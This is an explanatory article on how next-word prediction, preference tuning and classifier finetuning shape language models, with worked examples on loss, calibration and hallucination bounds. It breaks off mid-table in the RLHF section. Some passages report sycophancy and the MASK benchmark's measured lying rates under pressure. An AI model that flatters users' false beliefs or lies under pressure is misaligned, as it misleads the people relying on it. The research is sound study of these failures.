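# How Training Objectives Shape a Language Model: Next-Word Prediction, Preference Tuning and Classifier Finetuning

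## What a training objective is

A training objective is a quantity that training tries to minimize or maximize by adjusting a machine-learning model. It is called a loss if it is minimized and a reward if it is maximized. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the objective must be a number that a computer can calculate from the model's output. Developers may want a model to be helpful, truthful or harmless, but these qualities are not numbers, so developers choose something computable to stand in for them.

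Three such stand-ins shape much of how language models behave: predicting the next word of existing text, producing answers that people prefer, and assigning labels from a fixed list. Developers use models trained to assign labels to screen messages for harmful content. These filters have a reputation for being dependable, while chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. Whether models classify harm more reliably than they tell the truth, and whether the training objective is the reason, depends on what each objective scores.

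### Tokens, parameters and the loss

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In English most tokens are roughly words. In other languages they tend to be smaller. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. The model computes the probabilities with a neural network, which is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. Training changes the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them.

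Jurafsky and Martin use the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The network gives each token a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, here 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If the training text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.5. The loss is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0.

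To reduce the loss, training uses the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss rises as each adjustable number rises. For the raw scores, the gradient is the model's probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the token that came and 0 for all others. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) calls this the prediction error. For "all" it is 0.44 − 1 = −0.56, and for the other three tokens it is +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08. Gradient descent moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss, so one step of size 1 on the scores would raise the score of "all" by 0.56 and lower the others by 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. After the softmax, the new scores give "all" a probability of 0.64, and the loss falls to about 0.45. With a reward, the step goes up the slope instead of down, and outputs that earned a high reward become more likely.

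In practice, training changes the parameters that determine the scores, by tiny amounts over an enormous number of steps. Every prediction uses the same parameters, so a step taken for one text also changes the predictions for others. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the mathematics of this effect to estimate how training on one prompt changes a model's response to another.

### Pretraining and finetuning

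Pretraining is the first long run of these steps. The model processes text from the web, books and code, and at each position the loss compares its prediction with the token that came next. The text often runs to 5 to 50 trillion tokens, according to Lambert (2026) in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Nobody has to label it, because the next token is already there. The result is called a base model. Predicting text well takes a good deal of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned some arithmetic will better predict the word after "The square root of 4 is". The model also learns other patterns in the text. Jurafsky and Martin note that a model may learn to associate professors only with male pronouns if it sees enough sentences beginning "The professor said that".

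Finetuning is further training of a pretrained model on new and usually much smaller data. Base models need it because they continue text instead of answering. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, an early GPT model produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old", which is a reasonable next line in a list of such requests. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model on tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with an answer the developers chose. The objective is still next-word prediction, but the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, and the instruction serves as context.

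### The three objectives and one message

Preference tuning and classifier finetuning do change what the objective scores.

| Training objective | Data | What the objective scores | What a perfect score requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | Existing text, without labels | The probability of each token that actually came next | Probabilities that match how often each continuation follows in such text, true or false |
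| Preference tuning | Prompts with two or more answers, and a rater's choice between them | How well an answer does by the raters' preferences, usually less a charge for moving away from the starting model | Answers that raters prefer to the alternatives, reached without straying far from the starting model |
| Classifier finetuning | Texts, each with a label from a fixed list | The probability of the correct label | Full probability on the annotators' label for every text |

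Nothing in the last column requires truth. The data can still favor true statements if the text is accurate, the raters check facts, or the labels happen to be "true" and "false", but it doesn't always. In one comparison that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public preference dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The preferred answer includes the false claim that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". The rejected answer was just "Yes", and training on comparisons seems to help as long as the chosen answer is the better of the two.

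The message "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, right?" can serve as an example for all three objectives. The wall is not visible from the Moon. NASA's *China's Wall Less Great in View from Space* (2005) traces the idea back to at least 1938 and quotes the Apollo 12 astronaut Alan Bean, who said that no man-made object is visible from there.

A base model continues the text it is given, and the continuation depends on where similar sentences tend to occur. It might be a forum reply that agrees, a reply that objects, or the next question in a quiz. Lambert gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training after pretraining, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

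A preference-tuned model replies to the user, and its reply may well be that this is a popular myth, since raters who know the facts will prefer a correction. But the "right?" shows what the user believes, and a rater who shares the belief may prefer a reply that confirms it. Agreement with a user's false belief is common in tuned models and is called sycophancy.

A guard model, which is a language model finetuned to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, outputs "safe" for the message. It can do so through next-word prediction, by comparing the probabilities of the tokens "safe" and "unsafe", much as Jurafsky and Martin compare "positive" with "negative" to classify a sentence's sentiment. The label is correct because the message breaks no plausible content policy, the written rules on what counts as harmful. But the label doesn't indicate anything about the wall. The model should also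 output "safe" for "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon, right?", and for a chatbot's reply whether it corrects the user or agrees.

### Measuring the errors

Predicted probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the predicted events happen. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts a 70% chance of rain on a number of days. The model is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of those days.

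Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines it by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 48 of the 60 right, so its accuracy in that bin is 80% and the gap is 0.10. It gets 22 of the 40 right, so its accuracy there is 55% and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where 0 would be perfect.

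A low ECE does not make a model good at its task. Pavlovic imagines ten pictures, seven of which show cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence. Its ECE is 0, but it will never recognize a dog. ECE also depends on the number of bins. Pavlovic's toy set of nine predictions has an ECE of 0.10 with five bins and about 0.18 with ten.

The two basic measures of a detector such as a guard model are its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items it flags, and its miss rate, the share of harmful items it doesn't flag. If 50 of 1,000 messages are harmful and a guard model flags 40 of those 50, its miss rate is 20%. If it also flags 19 of the 950 harmless messages, its false-alarm rate is only 2%, but 19 of its 59 flags, nearly a third, are mistakes because harmless messages are so much more common.

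Both rates depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a message. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but raises more false alarms. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful message scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged but could ruin the calibration.

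### Truthfulness and honesty

These figures don't show why a model gives a false answer. If a chatbot confirms that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, it may represent the myth as true, or it may represent the fact correctly and output the opposite. *Representation Engineering* (2023) distinguishes these cases by defining a truthful model as one that avoids asserting false statements and an honest model as one that asserts what it represents as true. A model that repeats the myth because it represents it as true is honest but not truthful.

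Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test that separates honesty from accuracy. They first give a model a task, such as writing a press statement, that gives it a reason to misstate a fact. Then they ask it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. If the statement made under pressure contradicts that belief, they count it as a lie. Among the ten models for which they list lying rates, all from early 2025 or before, the rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those with more training compute had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty scores probably reflect design decisions and finetuning more than abilities from pretraining.

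The test depends on its working definition of belief, which is a weak point in any discussion of honest models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. A model may also have no belief on the matter. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that a wrong answer to an ordinary general-knowledge question more often comes from making something up than from a false belief. A made-up answer of this kind, plausible but false and presented as fact, is usually called a hallucination. A wrong answer about the Great Wall may instead come from a false belief, since the myth has been in print for decades.

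### Several objectives in one model

A chatbot is normally trained on several objectives in sequence. Jurafsky and Martin list four stages: pretraining, instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The later stages have come to use more data. By Lambert's rough figures, OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 used about 10,000 instruction examples and 100,000 preference comparisons, and Tülu 3, two years later, used about a million of each. Guard models are also trained on more than one objective, since each starts as a pretrained language model.

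Later training does not simply overwrite earlier training. Huang and colleagues trained models toward a behavior, such as safe answers, and then finetuned them on other data that weakened it. When they brought the original data back, the models recovered the behavior faster than they had first learned it, so the earlier stage had left a trace that their outputs no longer showed. How much the later stages add is disputed. Lambert thinks the base model sets a ceiling and later training has mostly drawn out what was already there, though he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Either way, it is hard to attribute an error to a single objective. A wrong "yes" about the Great Wall could come from the myth's popularity in web text, raters' preference for agreement, or both.

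An objective also leaves much of what a model learns undetermined. The loss depends only on the model's outputs for the training examples, and many different settings of its billions of parameters give almost the same outputs on those examples but different outputs on other text. Sometimes the result is useful. Jurafsky and Martin report that instruction-tuned models seem to learn to follow instructions in general, not just to do the tasks in their training data. But toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in African American English, presumably because some of its wording was correlated with the label "toxic" in their training examples. A guard model that outputs "safe" for the Great Wall question may have learned something close to the content policy, or only that questions about monuments are never labeled "unsafe". Both would give the same loss if the training data contained no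 monument questions labeled "unsafe".

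## Next-word prediction and why it produces falsehoods

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it assigned to each next word in the text. If a false sentence is common in the text, the model lowers its loss by predicting it. But a model also produces falsehoods that nobody wrote, such as an invented date of birth. It would do this even if every sentence in the training text were true.

### Matching the text

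Suppose that 80% of the sentences beginning "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra", which is correct, and 20% with "Sydney". If a model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average cross-entropy loss on these sentences is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q)

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

| Prediction (Canberra / Sydney) | Loss when the text has "Canberra" | Loss when the text has "Sydney" | Average loss |
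|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 99 / 1 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.93 |
| 100 / 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite |

The average loss is lowest at 80/20, where the prediction matches the text. The 99/1 prediction is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 0.43 nats higher because it gives each "Sydney" sentence a much larger loss. For any mix of continuations, the average loss is lowest when the prediction matches the mix. That minimum is the entropy of the text (here 0.50 nats), which measures how unpredictable the text is. The excess over it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Minimizing cross-entropy therefore means imitating the text, including its errors.

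Even a model that represents the right answer does best to give Sydney a probability of one in five. It can improve only by using the context to work out which sentences will be wrong. An encyclopedia will rarely name Sydney, but a forum post full of other mistakes may. A better model would predict these errors more accurately rather than avoid them, giving Sydney almost no probability in the encyclopedia and much more in the forum post.

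The output also depends on how developers set the model to choose words from its probabilities. If it samples words in proportion to their probabilities, it will answer "Sydney" one time in five. If it always takes the most probable word, it will answer "Canberra" every time. But this only helps when most texts are correct. If most texts repeat a myth, the model will repeat it every time.

### Copied misconceptions

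A language model trained on text that contains falsehoods can repeat them, a problem computer scientists call "garbage in, garbage out". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the causes of false output and cites studies of memorized conspiracy theories and of medical models trained on poisoned data. It also cites TruthfulQA, a test that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022 to measure how far models mimic human falsehoods. The test uses questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The largest models tested were generally the least truthful, as one would expect if larger models match their training text more closely.

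TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. The models tested on it were far weaker than today's, and most had little training beyond next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues note that later stages of training reduce such errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Frequent associations can also override what is in the prompt. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes earlier work on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some models relied on whether the conclusion appeared in their pretraining text instead of on the premise. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) also counts outdated and conflicting text among the causes of hallucination.

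A classifier trained on wrong labels will reproduce them too, so none of this is specific to next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues consider the similarity too obvious to need a formal treatment, and their main argument is about text without errors.

### Falsehoods from error-free text

*Nature* published a revised version of the argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI.

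Their standard example is a birthday. After the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a model will have learned to predict a date. If that birthday is missing from its training text, the model can do no better than spread its probability over all possible dates, so whichever one it outputs will almost certainly be wrong. The 2025 version reports a test of this on DeepSeek-V3, a tuned chatbot, which was asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the birthday is in the autumn.

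Abstaining would increase the model's loss here. Suppose the text always has a date after "was born on". A model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or about 5.9 nats. If it moved half of its probability to "I don't know", each date would get half as much, and the loss would rise by ln 2, or about 0.7 nats.

Generalizing this result takes some care because some models make no errors. A model could always output "I don't know", repeat a random document from its error-free training text, or match the true distribution of text perfectly, though the last would need a prohibitive amount of data. The first two predict text very badly, so the proof has to use the fact that pretraining produces models that predict it well.

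### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with classification. They start from a finite set of plausible texts and divide it into valid texts, V, and errors, E, with |V| and |E| as the number of texts in each. The training text comes from a distribution p that never produces an error. The model has its own distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to texts in E.

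They then define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid, in which the task is to tell valid texts from errors. Half of the examples are valid texts drawn from p, and half are errors drawn uniformly from E. A language model can serve as the classifier without further training. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and an error otherwise. A uniform draw from E produces each error with probability 1/|E|, so a text above this threshold is more likely to come from the model than from such a draw.

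Let err_iiv be the share of examples that this classifier gets wrong. For any model at all,

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the difference between the share of the model's probability that lies on texts above the threshold and the share of real text that lies above it.

The birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the plausible texts are the 365 statements that give Kalai a date of birth. One is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the classifier labels every statement an error. It is right about all the errors and wrong about the valid statement, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No statement has a probability above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

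The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the classifier's only mistakes are errors that it labels valid. Each of these errors makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability of more than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. These errors therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's.

Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid texts that the classifier labels errors. Suppose they make up 30% of real text, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is small, the model also puts about 30% of its probability below the threshold. Little of that can be on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must be on errors, so these mistakes also add about twice their share of the test to the model's error rate. Adding the contributions from above and below the threshold gives the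 bound.

### Why δ is small after pretraining

The bound would be useless if δ were usually large. Kalai and colleagues argue that minimizing cross-entropy keeps it small.

Suppose 70% of the model's probability is above the threshold but only 60% of real text is. One could multiply all of the model's probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale the whole distribution to total 1. At s = 1, before any change, the slope of the loss with respect to s is 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10, and its size is exactly δ. This slope has the same form as the prediction error for a single token, the model's probability minus what actually occurred, but it applies to a whole group of texts. Because the slope is positive, a slightly smaller s would lower the loss. The best value is about 0.64, which lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats. If a model is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment, its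 δ is 0 at a minimum of the loss, because the adjustment can't lower the loss any further.

The loss in this argument is averaged over fresh text from the same source, not over the training documents. A model that memorized its training documents and assigned zero probability to all other text would have a low training loss but a large δ. Pretrained models don't seem to do this. Kalai and colleagues cite studies that found pretrained models calibrated in related senses, although tuning often changes that.

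A small δ is a very weak form of calibration because it concerns a single threshold, whereas expected calibration error covers the whole range of confidence. A model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of 0 without having learned anything. The result is stronger because the proof requires so little of the model.

The argument also applies to any model that training has fitted to the distribution of text, so a model that produced whole documents at once, rather than one word at a time, would have the same problem.

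### Facts that appear only once

The most quoted consequence concerns arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from patterns. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an early version of it for a setting without prompts or abstentions, both of which the later papers include.

We first need to know how often a question will concern a fact that is missing from the training text. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate this from the text alone. The probability that the next item is new is roughly the share of items so far that appeared exactly once. This works because an item removed at random from the collection can stand in for the next one to arrive, and it is new to the rest only if it appeared once.

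Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, making them what Kalai and colleagues call singletons. Then about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will belong to people whose birthdays aren't in the text. The model can't have learned these dates, but if it is calibrated, it will still give a date as often as the text does, and 364 out of 365 of these answers will be wrong. Its overall error rate on birthdays will be at least about 20%.

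The theorem holds even for a model that remembers every singleton perfectly. Singletons matter because they indicate how much else is missing from the training text. The 20% is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions Einstein's birthday eight times and two other people's once each, its singleton rate is 2 out of 10, although two of the three people are singletons. The error rate is likewise weighted by how often each question comes up.

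The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its main step is that the training text carries no information about the missing answers, so one can imagine drawing them at random after training has finished. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of possible errors for any question. "At least about 20%" is fair only for large N. With a million birthday examples and a δ of 0, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%. With a billion it is about 19%.

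The supplement also describes a calibrated model that memorizes every answer it has seen and guesses evenly on the rest, and its error rate is close to this minimum. So, given enough data, the singleton rate is roughly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not fix this, because the theorem already counts abstentions as valid and allows the text to contain many of them. If 30% of the text's responses to a question are abstentions, a calibrated model abstains 30% of the time and guesses otherwise. It has learned how often writers abstain, which has little to do with the information the model lacks.

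### Spelling, capitals and counting letters

Base models rarely misspell words, although nobody labels misspellings for them either. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the research, explains the difference with pet photos. Given millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog", an algorithm can learn to tell them apart. If the photos were labeled with the pets' birthdays instead, even the best algorithm would fail, because nothing in a photo indicates the date. Spelling can be learned, as the difference between cats and dogs can, because it follows patterns that recur throughout the text.

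Pretraining text does not label false statements as false, and OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it harder for a model to learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. Labels alone would not solve the problem, because a classifier trained on millions of true and false birthdays would still have to guess about a person who was not in its training data.

Country capitals don't follow a pattern, but they appear often in the training text. Their singleton rate is close to 0, so the bound doesn't predict errors on them, and models rarely get them wrong. If a model says Australia's capital is Sydney, it probably had enough information to answer correctly, but it may have copied the mistake from the text or learned to associate Australia with its largest city.

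Some errors come from the model's design. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. The rule for counting letters is simple, but the model receives the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

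A model's design can leave it unable to represent a pattern. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from only the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same predictions for both, even though the first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". If both sentences are equally common, the model must be wrong at least half the time.

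The singleton result does not easily explain invented references, which have been one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Published work tends to be mentioned in several places, such as the author's website, a CV and other papers' reference lists, so its singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that the result gives only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. That is reasonable, but it means that rarity in the training text explains only some of the errors.

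Limited memory could explain other falsehoods. The singleton theorem puts no limit on how much a model can store. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite case, in which the training text contains every true fact but the model can retain only a limited amount of information about each. If the model retains R nats per fact and accepts every true claim, it must also accept at least a fraction e^−R of the false ones, in the limit where true claims are rare. With 3 nats per fact, that is about 5%, or 18 of the 364 wrong dates for a birthday. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim makes the model accept fewer false claims but also reject some true ones.

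In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) found that a small network with 15,145 parameters, one for each fact it had to learn, gave most false claims low scores but scored some as high as the true ones. Xu and colleagues add that general rules and arbitrary facts compete for the same memory, so a model can get better at the rules without becoming more reliable on the facts.

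### How far the premises hold

Kalai and colleagues assume error-free training text to make their case harder to establish. They expect errors in the text to increase false output. They don't prove this, but the Canberra example suggests why it should usually be true.

The assumption about random errors is more limiting. The errors in the Is-It-Valid test are all equally common, but in practice a model is much more likely to make some errors than others. Suppose the text always gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, and the plausible errors are 1,000 other Australian cities and towns. A model gives Canberra a probability of 80% and Sydney 20%, perhaps because it associates Sydney with Australia. Used as a classifier, the model is nearly perfect, since it accepts Canberra and rejects every wrong answer except Sydney. Its err_iiv is therefore 0.0005, and the bound is 2 × 0.0005 − 1/1,000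 − 0 = 0, while the model's actual error rate is 20%. The theorem still holds, but the bound can be 0 even when a model often repeats one attractive falsehood, and many misconceptions are of that kind. The bound is most useful for facts like birthdays, where all the wrong answers are about equally plausible.

The set of plausible texts also has to be fixed in advance, and the strength of the bound depends heavily on what the set includes. For a date in a set format, there are 364 errors, so the correction |V|/|E| is tiny. For a yes-or-no question there is only one error, so the correction is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. The version with prompts divides the largest number of valid answers to any prompt by the smallest number of errors for any prompt, so a single yes-or-no question among the prompts makes the whole bound vacuous. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result, without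 the correction, for multiple-choice questions with exactly one right answer.

Open-ended requests fit the framework less well. A biography, for example, can be true in an enormous number of ways. The framework also counts it as a single error whether it contains one false date or twenty, a limitation the 2025 paper acknowledges. The singleton theorem assumes that each fact can be written in only one way, and Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when there are several.

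Finally, the theorem assumes that a missing answer is completely random, which is nearly true of birthdays. But a model could often guess a person's native language from their name and country, and would then do better than the singleton rate suggests. It is not clear how many of the facts people ask about are as arbitrary as birthdays.

### Experiments on the singleton rate

The 20% for birthdays is an illustration, not a measurement. Testing the result on a commercial model would require its training text, which outsiders rarely have, so researchers have trained small models on text they control.

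Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, started with bigram models, which predict each item in a list from the one before it. Each fact was a list of an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, taken from a film database. They trained each model on 10,000 facts drawn with replacement, and changed the singleton rate by varying how unevenly the facts repeated. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false lists among the models' outputs rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

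In these bigram models, the rate of false output rises with the singleton rate, as the theory predicts, but is about half as high, so 20% singletons would go with about 10% false output. The theory allows this because its bound subtracts miscalibration, and Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. A model's error rate therefore can't be determined from the singleton rate alone.

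They then finetuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%, and lower rates again went with fewer false statements. To test the other half of the theory, they deliberately made the models less calibrated. For the smallest T5 model, they repeated 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training. False output fell by about 40%, and accuracy on direct questions stayed at about its level before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but false output remained high.

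This supports a trade-off between calibration and false output but doesn't isolate it, because repetition may simply lead the model to output the repeated facts more often, as Miao and Kearns warn. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots, late repetition increased false output and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. The journal version lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of the Georgia Institute of Technology. These match the initials and employers of Kalai and Vempala, so the check was not entirely independent of the theory's authors.

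*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) examined how often large models invent codes when they match medical terms to a standard list. It found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it. But the frequencies came from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries, not from the models' training text, and the two could differ a lot. The models had also had much further training after pretraining. The result is a reason to doubt that rarity explains every invented detail, but it doesn't test the theorem.

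### Abstention and whether hallucination is inevitable

The bound on errors depends on δ, so a model can avoid errors if δ grows. If "I don't know" is added to the birthday example as a second valid text, a model that always outputs it makes no errors, but it no longer imitates the real text, which always gives the date. All of the model's probability is on a text above the threshold, and none of the real text is above it. So δ is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound falls just below 0.

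Kalai and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as inevitable only for base models. Their example of a system that avoids it combines a database of answers with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. They also write that tuned models should be poorly calibrated in this sense, though the confidence these models state can still be accurate. A model that declines to name a date, for example, could correctly give any particular guess a 1 in 365 chance of being right. However, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual grading of answers discourages abstention.

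Mohsin and colleagues claim that hallucination is inevitable for any model. One of their proofs lists every possible model and every possible input, then defines the correct answers so that the first model is wrong on the first input, the second on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in every case. Both proofs apply to models that must commit to an answer. The first also shows only that some set of correct answers would make each model wrong on some input, not that the facts people ask about do so. Mohsin and colleagues recognize that a model could refuse, but they treat refusal as showing that the model is incomplete. If "I don't know" is an acceptable answer, their proofs don't conflict with Kalai and colleagues' position, because a model that can't answer everything correctly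 can still avoid asserting falsehoods.

Giving up calibration isn't enough by itself to prevent falsehoods, though. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use Kalai and Vempala's original framework to study the probability a model gives to statements that are not in its training text. They prove that nearly all of this probability will usually fall on false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated, and that only a model that never goes beyond its training text avoids this.

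This relies on a strong premise, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Few possible statements are true, so a model that makes a new one would almost always be wrong. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that scientific discovery would then be impossible for any learning algorithm. They assume instead that the training text makes some unseen statements more plausible than the rest. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that generates them will produce, on average, one discovery for every falsehood. In experiments on materials science and gene regulation, they trained models on data with different singleton rates, and higher rates consistently led to more correct new results.

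So a model that never went beyond its training text would avoid these falsehoods but would also never produce a new truth. Das and Srivastava suggest that the problem is a lack of feedback about which new statements are true. Next-word prediction doesn't provide any. If people or other systems evaluate a model's outputs and developers retrain it on the results, it may be able to keep making new statements while getting fewer of them wrong.

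## How preference tuning changes a model's answers

Next-word prediction scores a model only on existing text. Preference tuning supplies some of the missing feedback by scoring answers that the model generated. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the need for this with a misconception that half of all people believe. A base model that matches its training text may assert the misconception in roughly half of its answers on the subject. A model should have information about the misconception, but nobody wants it to claim that often that the misconception is true.

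### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with an instruction-tuned model. Developers give it a prompt, sample two or more answers, and ask a rater which is better. For the question "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon, right?", one answer might correct the myth and another might confirm it. Raters' judgments are often easier to collect than good answers written by experts.

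Raters can't judge every answer that comes up in training, so developers use their comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. It is often a copy of the instruction-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links these scores to the raters' choices. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is

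exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that one answer is preferred over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and 88% when it is higher by 2. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so a single reward has no meaning on its own.

The reward model's loss is again a cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. Suppose the correction has a reward of 1.5 and the confirmation 0.5. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the correction and 1.31 if they chose the confirmation. If 73% of raters choose the correction, the average loss is lowest when the correction's reward is 1 higher than the confirmation's. The reward model therefore learns to imitate raters, including their mistakes, much as a base model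 learns to imitate text. Its accuracy can also vary by subject.

The formula also loses some information. A 73% preference could mean that every rater leans slightly toward the correction, or that 73% firmly prefer it and the rest firmly prefer the confirmation. And if most raters prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

### Reward minus the KL penalty

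In the last step of RLHF, the model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert notes that the reward applies to the whole answer, not to each token. OpenAI's InstructGPT used the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm for this step, and PPO became the standard.

Maximizing the reward alone would cause problems. A reward model is accurate only for answers similar to the ones it was trained on, and the tuned model might end up giving a single high-scoring answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's probabilities away from those of the starting model. The objective for each prompt is

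average reward − (1/β) × KL(tuned model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence here is the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, averaged over the tuned model's answers. β is the strength of optimization, and a larger β makes the penalty smaller. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use β this way in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, but Rafailov and colleagues use it for the inverse, so a β of 0.1 in their notation would be 10 here.

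Suppose the starting model corrects the Great Wall myth in 30% of its answers and confirms it in the other 70%. Corrections get a reward of 1 and confirmations get 0.

| New probability of a correction | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 2 |
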